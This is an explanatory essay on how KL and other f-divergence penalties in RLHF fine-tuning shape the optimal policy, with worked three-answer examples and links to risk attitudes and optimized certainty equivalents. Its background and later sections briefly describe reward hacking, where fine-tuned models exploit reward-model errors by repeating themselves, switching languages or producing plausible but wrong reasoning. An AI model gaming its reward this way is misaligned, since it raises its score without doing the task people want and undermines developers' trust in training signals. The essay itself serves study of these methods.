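# What risk attitude a divergence penalty imposes on a fine-tuned policy

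## Divergence penalties and risk attitudes: the background

When developers fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, receives a score, or reward, for each, and shifts towards the answers that scored well. A divergence penalty is a term that developers subtract from the reward. It measures how far the model has moved from the version that existed before this training. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, but *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists recent attempts with others, including chi-squared and a KL divergence with its two arguments exchanged.

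Some formulas in the economic theory of how a decision-maker values a gamble closely resemble those for a fine-tuned model, with the same exponentials, logarithms and powers. This suggests that choosing a divergence may also mean choosing an attitude to risk, perhaps unintentionally. Whether it does depends on what "risk" means, and answering that first requires some definitions from both economics and fine-tuning.

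### Fine-tuning on a single prompt

Suppose a model can give only three answers to a prompt: A, B and C. Real models have far more possible answers, but the theory is the same. A policy assigns a probability to each answer. The model's policy before reinforcement learning starts is the *reference policy*, written π0, and it usually comes from a model already trained on example answers. Each answer y also has a reward r(y). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a second network that developers fit to people's choices between pairs of answers. For mathematics or code, it can come from a program that checks the result.

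| Answer | Probability under π0 | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 |

The reference policy earns 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 on average. If reward were the only consideration, the best policy would give C every time. The usual training objective has a second term:

expected reward − β × divergence = Σ π(y) r(y) − β D(π, π0)

Here π is the fine-tuned policy and β is the *penalty strength*. A larger β keeps π closer to π0, which leaves less room to increase reward. With many prompts, the objective averages this quantity over them.

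Developers penalize divergence because the reward is rarely exactly what they care about. A reward model learns from a limited set of human comparisons, and its scores for unfamiliar answers can be badly off. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) justifies the penalty on the grounds that a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit these errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes failures in which models repeat themselves, switch languages, fill their answers with special characters, or produce mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow to an extremely wrong answer. Raising the training reward without raising the real one is called reward hacking. The reference policy also has qualities that the reward may not measure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) mentions fluency, instruction following, and a tendency to give reasonable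 responses.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as "a last-resort hedge". The penalty limits the damage a faulty reward can do by limiting how far the policy may move, but training still maximizes that reward. The paper also cites two projects from 2025 that trained reasoning models with no KL penalty. One of them used rule-based rewards, which probably leave fewer errors to exploit than a learned reward model does. The penalty is still the norm in RLHF itself, and Lambert describes a KL distance to the reference policy as the most popular form of regularization in 2026.

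### The family of divergences

These divergences all compare the two policies answer by answer, using the *density ratio* t = π(y)/π0(y), which is the factor by which fine-tuning multiplies the probability of answer y. If fine-tuning changes the probabilities of answers A, B and C from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), then t is ½ for A, 1 for B and 4 for C.

To get an *f-divergence*, take a convex function f (one whose graph curves upwards) with f(1) = 0, apply it to every density ratio, and average the results with the reference policy's probabilities as weights:

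D(π‖π0) = Σ π0(y) f(π(y)/π0(y))

The density ratio averages to 1 under π0, because the π0 in the weight cancels the π0 in the ratio and leaves Σ π(y) = 1. By convexity, D is therefore never negative, and it is zero when the two policies agree.

Different choices of f give different divergences, and a single dial runs through most of the familiar ones. The *α-divergences* have

f(t) = (t^α − αt + α − 1) / (α(α − 1)).

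At α = 0 and α = 1 the denominator is zero, so we use the limits of the formula, which are the two KL divergences. In the table, "partial shift" is the move to (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), and "always C" is the policy (0, 0, 1).

| α | Divergence | f(t) | D for the partial shift | D for always C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | forward KL, KL(π0‖π) | −ln t + t − 1 | 0.28 | infinite |
| ½ | Hellinger | 2(√t − 1)² | 0.30 | 2.74 |
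| 1 | reverse KL, KL(π‖π0) | t ln t − t + 1 | 0.35 | 2.30 |
| 2 | chi-squared | ½(t − 1)² | 0.53 | 4.50 |

The last column does not rise or fall steadily with α because moving all the probability to C involves two changes, and α affects their penalties in opposite ways. A and B disappear (t = 0), and C becomes ten times likelier (t = 10). Going down the table, f(0) falls from infinity under forward KL to 2, 1 and ½, while f(10) rises from about 6.7 to 9.4, 14.0 and 40.5. A low α therefore heavily penalizes abandoning an answer that the reference model would give, and a high α heavily penalizes amplifying one.

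For small changes the four hardly differ. The second derivative of f is t^(α − 2), which equals 1 at t = 1 whatever α is, so every member of the family has the same curvature around "no change". That is what the factors 2 and ½ in the table are for, and it means that one value of β has about the same force under each divergence as long as the policy stays near π0. Roger, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning*, use exactly this scaling. Others do not. Wu and colleagues take (t − 1)² for chi-squared, without the ½, so the same β gives twice the penalty there. (They also leave out the "+ t − 1" and "− t + 1" in the two KL rows, which makes no difference, since those terms average to zero.)

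Belousov and Peters (2019), in *Entropic Regularization of Markov Decision Processes*, point out that exchanging the two policies in an α-divergence turns α into 1 − α. The exchange therefore swaps forward and reverse KL and leaves the Hellinger divergence, at α = 1/2, unchanged.

### Forward, reverse, and other traps in the notation

Different papers use "forward" and "reverse" KL for opposite directions. Wu and colleagues call KL(π‖π0), the standard fine-tuning penalty, the *reverse* KL, as does Lambert. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) calls it the "forward" KL and uses "reverse" for KL(π0‖π). Many authors write only "KL" and show the direction in the formula.

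As in the table, **reverse KL is KL(π‖π0) and forward KL is KL(π0‖π)** from here on. Reverse KL averages over the fine-tuned model's answers. The training program is already sampling these, so it can estimate reverse KL from them by subtracting the reference model's log-probability of each token from the current model's. Forward KL requires an average over the reference model's answers instead.

Lambert's chapter also uses "forward" and "reverse" for a different comparison. It describes supervised fine-tuning as minimizing a forward KL and reinforcement learning as minimizing a reverse KL, but both divergences are between the trained policy and a target policy, such as the one that would be optimal for the reward, rather than between the trained policy and π0.

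The Greek letters also vary in meaning between papers. Wu et al. and Brekelmans et al. multiply the penalty by the inverse of a parameter (η and β, respectively), so a larger value means a weaker penalty. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), which treats f-divergence penalties for language models, uses a different scale for α. Its α equals 2α − 1, where the α in that expression is the one used here, so its zero gives Hellinger rather than forward KL.

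### What a risk attitude is

Economists define a gamble as a list of outcomes with their probabilities. A coin toss that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of $50, but many sensible people would rather have $50 for certain, or even $45.

Daniel Bernoulli offered an explanation in 1738, using an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* retells. A ticket gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, so it is worth 10,000 ducats on average. A rich man would do well to pay 9,000 ducats for it, but a pauper would not. Bernoulli's explanation was that an extra ducat matters less the more ducats one has. A person should therefore average the *utility* u(x) of each outcome x rather than the money. The *expected utility* of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability of that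 outcome. Only the shape of u matters, since adding a constant to it or multiplying it by a positive number changes no decision.

Units of expected utility are hard to interpret, so it helps to convert them back into money. The *certainty equivalent* of a gamble is the sure amount whose utility equals the gamble's expected utility. Someone is risk-averse if their certainty equivalent for the coin toss is below $50, risk-neutral if it is exactly $50, and risk-seeking if it is above $50. These cases correspond to a utility function that is concave (bends downwards), linear, and convex (bends upwards), respectively.

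How strongly does it bend? The second derivative u'' alone will not do as a measure, because it changes when one rescales u. Toda (2017), in *Risk Aversion*, gives a short derivation of the standard measure. A person with wealth w holds a small gamble ε that is zero on average, and would pay some amount m to be rid of it. At the point of indifference,

E[u(w + ε)] = u(w − m).

For small stakes the left side is roughly u(w) + ½ u''(w) Var(ε), where Var(ε) is the variance of the gamble, and the right side is roughly u(w) − u'(w) m. Setting them equal gives

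m ≈ ½ × (−u''(w)/u'(w)) × Var(ε).

The amount that the person would pay, the risk premium, is half the variance times a factor that depends on the person, −u''/u', called the *Arrow–Pratt coefficient*. It is positive for risk aversion and negative for risk seeking. It is named after Kenneth Arrow and John W. Pratt, whose 1964 paper *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (reprinted in 2013) is the classic source. *Attitudes Towards Risk*, a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, proves that if one person's coefficient is at least as high as another's at every level of wealth, then the first person's certainty equivalent is at most as high as the second's for every gamble, large or small.

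The coefficient may vary with wealth, and for most people it probably falls as they get richer. The simplest case is the one in which it is a constant, k. Integrating −u''/u' = k twice gives *exponential utility*,

u(x) = (1 − e^(−kx)) / k,

which turns into the straight line u(x) = x as k goes to zero. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion. The certainty equivalent then has a closed form, −(1/k) ln E[e^(−kx)].

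In the coin toss, a person with k = 0.01 per dollar has a certainty equivalent of −100 × ln(½ + ½e^(−1)), or about $38, so they would give up about $12 of expected value to avoid the uncertainty. The small-gamble formula gives a similar figure of $12.50, which is half of 0.01 times the variance of 50² = 2,500. With k = −0.01, the person likes the risk, and the toss is worth about $62 to them. Exponential utility is special because wealth doesn't affect these amounts. A person with k = 0.01 who received an extra $1,000 before the toss would still give up about $12 to avoid the uncertainty.

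### A linear objective with a curved penalty

The first term of the fine-tuning objective, Σ π(y) r(y), is an expected value with no utility function applied to the reward, so an even chance of rewards 0 and 2 counts as much as a sure reward of 1. This makes the term risk neutral by the definitions above. The penalty, however, is not linear in π, so the policy that maximizes the whole objective assigns probabilities that vary with reward along a curve whose shape depends on f.

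The three-answer example shows that the penalty does not simply put a utility function on the rewards that the fine-tuned model earns. Always giving C earns 2 for certain, while the partial shift earns 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, which is 1.1 on average. Anyone who prefers more reward to less would take the sure 2, whatever their attitude to risk. But with reverse KL and β = 1, the partial shift scores 1.1 − 0.35 = 0.75, always giving C scores 2 − 2.30 = −0.30, and leaving the policy alone scores 0.5. The partial shift also comes out ahead under the other three divergences.

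The two policies differ in how far each is from π0, which has no counterpart in expected utility theory. An investor chooses among gambles whose odds are fixed, whereas a developer who fine-tunes a model changes the odds and is penalized for the change. If a divergence penalty does impose a risk attitude, the attitude must concern something other than the spread of the fine-tuned model's own rewards. There are at least three candidates, and each raises a different question.

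1. **How does the objective value the reference model's spread of rewards?** For someone who samples answers from π0, the reward is a gamble: 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The best score that any policy can reach is a single number that depends on this gamble, much as a certainty equivalent does. Is there a utility function that yields the same number, and what is its Arrow–Pratt coefficient?

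2. **Which errors in the reward does the penalty guard against?** The 2 for answer C may be a mistake. Nobody knows the odds of that, so caution about it is not risk aversion in the sense of the coin toss. Economists speak of *ambiguity aversion* when a person is wary of not knowing the right probabilities or payoffs. Brekelmans and colleagues approach the penalty from this side, by way of an imaginary opponent who tampers with the rewards.

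3. **How does the objective treat chance that lies outside the model?** Answer B might earn its 1 only on average, because half of the users love it (a reward of 2) and the other half find it useless (0). No change of policy alters those odds. They belong to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls states, "things outside the decision-maker's control". Would a different divergence make such an answer any more or less attractive than one that earns exactly 1 every time?

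## How each divergence reweights the reference model's answers

All three questions concern the policy that scores highest on the objective. Under this policy, each answer's probability is its reference probability times a factor. For a given prompt, that factor depends only on the answer's reward, and the divergence determines how it varies with reward.

### Deriving the optimal policy

For a single prompt, the problem is to choose probabilities π(y) that maximize

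Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π0(y) f(π(y)/π0(y)),

where the probabilities must sum to 1 and none may be negative. The usual tool for a maximum under a constraint is a Lagrange multiplier. Subtract λ(Σ π(y) − 1) from the objective, where λ is a number to find later, and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero. The π0(y) in front of f cancels the one inside it, which leaves

r(y) − β f′(t) − λ = 0, with t = π(y)/π0(y),

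and therefore

**π(y) = π0(y) · (f′)⁻¹((r(y) − λ)/β).**

Here (f′)⁻¹ is the inverse of the derivative f′: it takes a value of f′ and returns the density ratio t that produces it.

In this equation, β f′(t) is the extra penalty for moving a little more probability to an answer, and λ is the net gain given up by taking that probability from other answers. λ is the same for every answer because they all draw on one total. An answer's probability rises until its reward minus the extra penalty falls to λ. Since f is convex, f′ increases with t, so answers with higher rewards always get higher density ratios.

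Sometimes the equation has no solution. Under chi-squared, f′(t) = t − 1, which cannot fall below −1 for any t ≥ 0. If an answer's reward is more than β below λ, moving the last of its probability to other answers still improves the objective, so the best choice is π(y) = 0. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) gives the general rule that an answer's probability can drop to exactly zero only if f′ is finite at t = 0. Among the α-divergences, this means α > 1. For α ≤ 1, f′ falls to minus infinity as t approaches zero, so even very poor answers keep some probability. Because plain chi-squared allows zero probabilities, Wu and colleagues leave it out of their version of the formula. They include a sum of chi-squared and reverse KL, because the KL term makes f′ fall to minus infinity at zero.

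The remaining unknown, λ, must make the probabilities sum to 1. For reverse KL, λ = β ln Σ π0(y) e^(r(y)/β). The other divergences often have no explicit formula for λ, but the sum of the probabilities falls as λ rises, so bisection can find the right value, as Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Softmax and Entropy*. Adding a constant to every reward raises λ by the same constant and changes nothing else, so only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt matter.

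The formula also covers the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the two KLs. Its f′ has a simple inverse, and both Labbi and colleagues and *EMA Policy Gradient* write out the optimum, with λ found numerically as usual. The claim in *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) that this divergence has no closed-form optimum is therefore too strong.

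### Four curves

For the α-divergences, f′(t) = (t^(α−1) − 1)/(α − 1), and the optimal density ratio is

t = [1 + (α − 1)(r − λ)/β]^(1/(α−1)).

The four main cases look quite different from one another.

| Divergence | f′(t) | Density ratio at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| forward KL | 1 − 1/t | β/(c − r), with c = λ + β |
| Hellinger | 2(1 − 1/√t) | (2β/(c − r))², with c = λ + 2β |
| reverse KL | ln t | e^((r − λ)/β) |
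| chi-squared | t − 1 | 1 + (r − λ)/β, or 0 if that is negative |

Under forward KL and Hellinger, c must be larger than the highest reward, and the density ratio rises steeply as a reward approaches c. The ratio is exponential in the reward under reverse KL, and linear with a floor at zero under chi-squared.

Developers often use the straight line without having chosen it. One common method is to sample many answers, keep the ones that succeed, and train the model to imitate them. By Bayes' rule, this multiplies an answer's probability by q/q̄, where q is the chance that the answer succeeds and q̄ is the reference policy's average success rate. This ratio equals 1 + (q − q̄)/q̄, which is the chi-squared formula with β = q̄. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves more generally that in tasks with many steps, imitating successes exactly solves an improvement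 problem with a limit on chi-squared divergence, where the data determine the limit. The resulting improvement can be very small. In Russo's example, a policy picks equally often between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. One round of imitation raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the available gain.

### Three answers at the same penalty strength

From here on, the example has an ordinary answer, a bad one, and a rare one with a high reward. The three answers in the previous section were too evenly spread to show how much these curves can differ.

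| Answer | Probability under π0 | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.90 | 0 |
| bad | 0.09 | −1 |
| rare | 0.01 | 3 |

The reference policy's average reward is −0.06. With β = 1, the optimal policies are as follows.

| Divergence | λ | Ordinary | Bad | Rare | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forward KL | 2.01 | 29.9% | 2.2% | 67.9% | 2.01 |
| Hellinger | 1.25 | 34.1% | 2.0% | 63.9% | 1.90 |
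| reverse KL | 0.13 | 79.4% | 2.9% | 17.7% | 0.50 |
| chi-squared | −0.06 | 95.4% | 0.5% | 4.1% | 0.12 |

The chi-squared row is easy to check by hand. As long as no density ratio is clipped to zero, λ is the reference policy's average reward, −0.06, so the density ratios are 1.06, 0.06 and 4.06. The reverse KL probabilities are the reference probabilities multiplied by e⁰, e⁻¹ and e³, then divided by their total, 1.134. The other two rows need a numerical search for c, which is 3.015 for forward KL and 3.250 for Hellinger.

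The rare answer is much likelier in the top two rows. Under forward KL, this happens because the marginal penalty for amplifying an answer never exceeds β, since f′(t) = 1 − 1/t stays below 1 however large t becomes. With β = 1 and a reward of 3 for the rare answer, λ must be above 2, or moving more probability to that answer would always improve the objective. When λ is above 2, the ordinary answer keeps less than a third of its reference probability and the bad one less than a quarter. Together they keep at most 32.25%, and the rare answer gets the rest.

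This argument barely depends on the rare answer starting at 1%. If the rare answer had started at one in a million, with the ordinary answer at 91% and the bad one still at 9%, it would still end up at about 67% under forward KL and 57% under Hellinger, where the extra penalty is capped at 2β. Under reverse KL it would end up at about 0.002%, because ln t has no cap.

For any α < 1, the cap is β/(1 − α), which goes to infinity as α approaches 1. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) illustrates the extreme case with a distribution that gives one of three outcomes zero probability. The α-divergence from this distribution to a policy that gives that outcome positive probability is finite for α < 1 and grows without limit as α approaches 1.

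### The slope of the log density ratio

A single formula summarizes how sharply each divergence separates two answers with slightly different rewards. Take the condition f′(t) = (r − λ)/β and differentiate both sides with respect to r, holding λ fixed, since both answers face the same price:

f″(t) · dt/dr = 1/β.

Dividing by t f″(t) turns the left side into the slope of ln t. For the α-family f″(t) = t^(α−2), so

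**d(ln t)/dr = 1/(β t f″(t)) = t^(1−α)/β.**

For reverse KL the slope is 1/β everywhere. One more unit of reward multiplies an answer's density ratio by e^(1/β), whether the answer is terrible or superb. For α below 1 the slope grows with t, so the policy discriminates most among the answers that it has already amplified. For α above 1 it shrinks with t, and the discrimination happens lower down. (With its sign reversed, the slope is also the Arrow–Pratt coefficient of a utility function, as the next section shows.)

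With β = 1, the slope at the rare answer is about 68 under forward KL, 8 under Hellinger, 1 under reverse KL and 0.25 under chi-squared. At the bad answer the order is reversed, with slopes of 0.25, 0.47, 1 and 17 respectively. To see what a slope of 68 means, suppose the reference policy also had a one-in-a-million chance of giving a fourth answer with a reward of 3.01, which is 0.01 more than the rare answer's. Forward KL would make the rare answer 68 times likelier than under the reference policy, and the fourth answer about 210 times likelier. Under reverse KL, the two density ratios would differ by 1%.

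*Entropic Regularization of Markov Decision Processes* shows that, in repeated updates from a uniform policy, a very large positive α removes the worst actions one at a time and keeps the rest about equally likely. A very large negative α picks out the best action and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the others. Both results fit the slope formula, under which the policy distinguishes between actions almost entirely at values of t below 1 when α is large and positive, and above 1 when α is very negative.

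Wu and colleagues study a policy that learns the reward from people's comparisons as it goes. Their upper bound on its regret, the total shortfall in the objective along the way, contains the slope's largest possible value. Apart from the factor 1/β, this value is 1 for reverse KL and the largest density ratio of any answer for forward KL. The guarantee is therefore weaker for a policy that amplifies some answers enormously, but such a policy may not actually learn more slowly, because the bound only limits how large the regret can be.

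### The same policy from a different reward

Because reverse KL produces an exponential, it can reproduce the optimum of any other f-divergence if the rewards change to suit. Suppose that some divergence leads to density ratios t(y), all of them positive. Give each answer the new reward

r̃(y) = β ln t(y)

and use a reverse KL penalty of the same strength. The optimal policy is proportional to π0(y) e^(r̃(y)/β), which is π0(y) t(y), the policy that the other divergence gave.

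*EMA Policy Gradient* derives this equivalence for forward KL and then for f-divergences in general. For forward KL, it proves that r̃ is an increasing and strictly convex function of r, so replacing r with r̃ stretches the differences between high rewards. For the whole α-family, the slope formula gives r̃ a slope of t^(1−α) in r, and t rises with r. The slope therefore increases with r when α is below 1, making r̃ convex, and decreases when α is above 1, making r̃ concave. A concave r̃ shrinks the differences between high rewards and stretches those between low ones.

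The next table gives the new rewards for the example at β = 1, shifted so that the ordinary answer stays at 0.

| Divergence | Bad | Ordinary | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| forward KL | −0.29 | 0 | 5.32 |
| Hellinger | −0.54 | 0 | 5.13 |
| reverse KL | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| chi-squared | −2.87 | 0 | 1.34 |

Replacing reverse KL with forward KL at β = 1 gives the same policy as keeping reverse KL, raising the rare answer's reward from 3 to 5.32, and removing most of the bad answer's shortfall. Switching to chi-squared is equivalent to cutting the rare answer's advantage by more than half and nearly tripling the bad answer's shortfall. To get the usual reverse-KL policy from a forward-KL penalty, a developer would have to compress the high rewards first. *EMA Policy Gradient* gives the formula for the compressed reward as a constant minus a multiple of e^(−r/β).

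The transformed reward in the table depends on λ, which depends on every other answer to the same prompt, so a programmer can't apply one fixed transformation to all prompts. For example, suppose the rare answer's reward rises from 3 to 12. Under chi-squared, λ moves from −0.06 to 0.03, the bad answer's density ratio falls from 0.06 to zero, and its transformed reward goes to minus infinity, even though its original reward hasn't changed.

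### Matching the expected reward

At equal β, the four policies' expected rewards range from 0.12 to 2.01. Some policies have moved much further from π0 than others, which hides any difference in how they moved. A second comparison therefore adjusts β for each divergence until all four policies have the same expected reward, 0.502, which is the value for reverse KL at β = 1.

| Divergence | β | Ordinary | Bad | Rare |
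|---|---|---|---|---|
| forward KL | 2.64 | 75.6% | 5.7% | 18.7% |
| Hellinger | 1.77 | 76.8% | 4.8% | 18.3% |
| reverse KL | 1 | 79.4% | 2.9% | 17.7% |
| chi-squared | 0.19 | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% |

The gap at the rare answer has almost closed, from 64 percentage points to 2. The policies now differ in the bad answer, which keeps nearly two-thirds of its reference probability under forward KL and disappears under chi-squared, as it does for any β of 0.94 or less. The bad answer keeps this much probability under forward KL because forward KL's slope is shallow wherever t is below 1. Its probability relative to the ordinary answer falls by only 24%, compared with 63% under reverse KL.

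The policies nearly agree about the rare answer partly because, in this example, it is the only answer with a positive reward. A policy that earns 0.502 must therefore give it a probability of (0.502 + the bad answer's probability)/3, whatever the divergence. Changing the bad answer's reward from −1 to +1 makes it fairly good, so a policy then has a choice of good answers. The policies are again matched on expected reward, now at 0.63, which reverse KL again earns at β = 1.

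| Divergence | Ordinary (reward 0) | Fairly good (reward 1) | Rare (reward 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| forward KL | 72.0% | 10.6% | 17.5% |
| Hellinger | 70.4% | 12.9% | 16.7% |
| reverse KL | 66.9% | 18.2% | 14.9% |
| chi-squared | 56.8% | 33.4% | 9.9% |

All four policies have the same average reward, but the rare answer accounts for 83% of it under forward KL and 47% under chi-squared. This difference matters a good deal if the reward of 3 is a mistake in the reward model, a case covered in the section on reward hacking.

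### What each comparison can show

The equal-β table shows what would happen if a developer changed the divergence in the training code and left the coefficient alone. The result depends heavily on how the code scales the divergence. *EMA Policy Gradient* defines the Hellinger divergence as half the quantity in the table of curves, and with that version and β = 1 the rare answer gets 90% instead of 64%. The same paper's chi-squared is twice the one here, which lowers the rare answer's share from 4.1% to 2.5%. Both rescalings change only the strength of the penalty and leave the shape of the policy's response to reward the same.

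Zhu and colleagues consider a reference policy that chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.98 and 0.02, where the rare action has a reward 0.6 higher. The rare action gets 6.3% under reverse KL and 90.5% under Jensen–Shannon, and they conclude that KL is too conservative. Their figures correspond to β = 0.5 for both penalties. But the Jensen–Shannon divergence, with its usual factor of ½, has only a quarter of reverse KL's curvature at t = 1, so the same β gives a much weaker penalty. Multiplying it by four to match the curvature gives the rare action about 12%. That is still double the share under KL, so the divergence's shape accounts for some of the original gap, but most of it came from the scale. Matching the expected reward would remove the gap, because with only two actions the average reward determines the policy.

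The matched-reward table instead shows which answers the reward comes from when a developer targets a given amount of it. Each row is the policy that reaches the target with the least divergence, by that row's own measure. Multiplying f by a constant changes the β needed to reach the target but not the policy, so the result does not depend on how f is scaled. This makes the table the fairer test of whether a divergence has its own risk attitude. It does not show what happens if a developer does not retune β, and it assumes that the training reward is accurate.

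One can also limit the divergence directly, as methods do when they restrict how far a policy may move in one update. Russo considers the highest probability an answer can reach within a fixed limit if it starts at a very small probability δ. This maximum shrinks like √δ under chi-squared, but only like 1/ln(1/δ) under reverse KL (which Russo calls "forward"). The figures below are for a limit of 0.5 and the scaling used here.

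| Divergence | Maximum from δ = 1% | Maximum from δ = 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|
| forward KL | 42% | 39% |
| Hellinger | 32% | 24% |
| reverse KL | 22% | 5% |
| chi-squared | 11% | 0.1% |

Under forward KL, the starting probability δ hardly matters when it is small, because the maximum approaches 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%, as δ goes to zero. Under chi-squared, the maximum for an answer that starts ten thousand times rarer is about a hundred times lower. A limit of 0.5 means something different under each divergence, so the columns, which show how quickly each maximum falls as the answer gets rarer, are more informative than the rows.

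These contrasts appear only when the policy has moved far from π0 on at least one answer, because the divergences are nearly identical close to π0. When β is large, every member of the α-family gives roughly the same straight line, t ≈ 1 + (r − r̄)/β, where r̄ is the reference policy's average reward. In the original example with β = 10, the rare answer's probability is between 1.3% and 1.4% under all four divergences.

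## When a penalty amounts to a utility function over reward

For a given prompt, the best attainable score on the training objective depends only on the distribution of rewards under the reference model, so it can serve as a kind of certainty equivalent for that distribution. For every f-divergence, there is a utility function that yields this score. That function is always convex, so the score values the distribution as a risk-seeker would.

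### From the penalty to a utility function

The link is an operation called the convex conjugate. For a convex function f, the conjugate f* is

f*(s) = the maximum over t ≥ 0 of s·t − f(t).

If a firm sells t units at a price of s each and spends f(t) to make them, then f*(s) is its highest possible profit.

Now take any policy π and any number λ. The probabilities sum to 1, so adding λ to the objective and subtracting λ Σ π(y) leaves it unchanged:

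Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π0(y) f(t) = λ + Σ π0(y) [t (r(y) − λ) − β f(t)].

By the definition of the conjugate, the square bracket can never exceed β f*((r − λ)/β). So no policy scores more than λ + β E[f*((r − λ)/β)], where E is the average under the reference policy. This bound holds for every λ, and the lowest such bound is exact: when λ is the Lagrange multiplier, the optimal density ratios maximize every bracket at once. The best attainable score is therefore

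**V = min over λ of { λ + β E[f*((r − λ)/β)] }.**

*f-Divergence constrained policy improvement* (Belousov and Peters, 2017) derives the same formula for an agent that chooses repeatedly from a fixed set of actions.

With U(x) = β f*(x/β), the formula becomes V = min over λ of {λ + E[U(r − λ)]}. The derivative of U at r − λ is the optimal density ratio t, so the marginal utility of a reward is the factor by which fine-tuning multiplies the probability of answers that earn it. This factor is larger for higher rewards, so U is convex.

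The table gives U for the four main divergences. The last column gives V at β = 1 for the ordinary, bad and rare answers (rewards 0, −1 and 3, with reference probabilities 90%, 9% and 1%).

| Divergence | U(x), with x = r − λ | V |
|---|---|---|
| forward KL | −β ln(1 − x/β) | 0.94 |
| Hellinger | x / (1 − x/(2β)) | 0.60 |
| reverse KL | β(e^(x/β) − 1) | 0.13 |
| chi-squared | x + x²/(2β), or −β/2 if x is below −β | 0.03 |

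The reference model's average reward is −0.06, and all four values are higher. They have to be, because a policy identical to π0 already scores −0.06.

### Optimized certainty equivalents

The duality predates RLHF by three decades. In *Expected Utility, Penalty Functions, and Duality in Stochastic Nonlinear Programming* (1986), Ben-Tal and Teboulle introduced what they called a "new certainty equivalent" while studying optimization problems with random constraints. A year later, *Penalty Functions and Duality in Stochastic Programming Via ϕ-Divergence Functionals* connected it through the conjugate to f-divergences, which this literature writes with a φ. In *An Old-New Concept of Convex Risk Measures* (2007), Ben-Tal and Teboulle renamed it the *optimized certainty equivalent* and proved that its negative satisfies the axioms for a convex risk measure in financial mathematics.

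For a gamble X and a concave utility function u, the definition, as Hamm, Salfeld and Weber (2013), in *Stochastic Root Finding for Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, give it, is

OCE(X) = max over η of { η + E[u(X − η)] }.

If someone has an uncertain income X next year and spends a fixed amount η of it today, the remainder, X − η, is worth u(X − η) to them. The optimized certainty equivalent is the value of the best split between today and next year, at which the expected marginal utility, E[u′(X − η)], equals 1. In fine-tuning, λ takes the place of η and marginal utility is the density ratio, so the same condition requires the density ratios to average to 1, which means that the new probabilities sum to 1.

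The fine-tuning value V has the same form as this definition, but with a minimum instead of a maximum and a convex U instead of a concave u. The two are related by V(r) = −OCE(−r), with u(x) = −U(−x).

Other penalties give other well-known quantities. *Constructing Uncertainty Sets for Robust Risk Measures* (Jin, Laeven and colleagues, 2024) lists a divergence that is zero when no density ratio exceeds a cap and infinite otherwise. In finance, this divergence leads to conditional value at risk, the average of the worst outcomes. A policy that maximizes reward under this penalty gets the average of the best outcomes instead. If the cap is ten, so that no answer can become more than ten times as likely, the value of the reference model in the example is the average reward of its best 10% of answers. These are the rare answer (1%) and part of the ordinary one (9%), so the value is 0.3.

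Ben-Tal and Teboulle proved the correspondence for bounded gambles, under some conditions on f. Černý, Ruf and Schweizer (2026) removed nearly all of these restrictions in *Cash-invariant hull representation of divergence preferences*. Their version requires only a convex f (with a mild continuity condition) and a gamble whose expected utility is above minus infinity at some level of wealth. For a language model with finitely many answers and finite rewards, the equivalence holds without technical caveats.

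### When an opponent chooses the probabilities

A convex utility is a strange thing to find here, since economists mostly use divergence penalties to describe caution. The difference lies in who picks the probabilities. Suppose that an opponent picks them to make the reward as low as possible, and pays for moving away from π0:

min over q of { Σ q(y) r(y) + β D(q, π0) }.

This value is always at or below the average reward. In the example, it ranges from −0.16 under forward KL to −0.13 under chi-squared, while the average is −0.06. The opponent has much less effect than the maximizing policy because the example has a large upside and a mild downside. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) states the general rule that, with the same KL penalty, the direction of the optimization determines the risk attitude.

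Decision theorists have worked mainly with the minimizing version. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) describes its two standard forms. In the *multiplier preferences* of Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, a decision-maker has a best guess about the probabilities but suspects it is wrong. They judge each option by its worst case over all other probabilities, with a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the best guess. The *variational preferences* of Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini replace the KL term with any suitable convex penalty, f-divergences included. Both forms use a utility function to express the decision-maker's attitude to known odds and, separately, a penalty to express how far they distrust the odds.

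The two attitudes can be impossible to tell apart from the outside, though. Someone with a linear utility and a KL cost values every gamble exactly as someone does who trusts the odds completely and has an exponential utility. So the formula alone cannot settle whether a penalty expresses risk aversion or ambiguity aversion; that takes a story about what the probabilities are and who controls them. In fine-tuning, π0 is nobody's belief about the world. It is a list of how often a model gives each answer, and the developer's own training run changes it. (The opponent of Brekelmans and colleagues changes the rewards and leaves the probabilities alone, which is a different game.)

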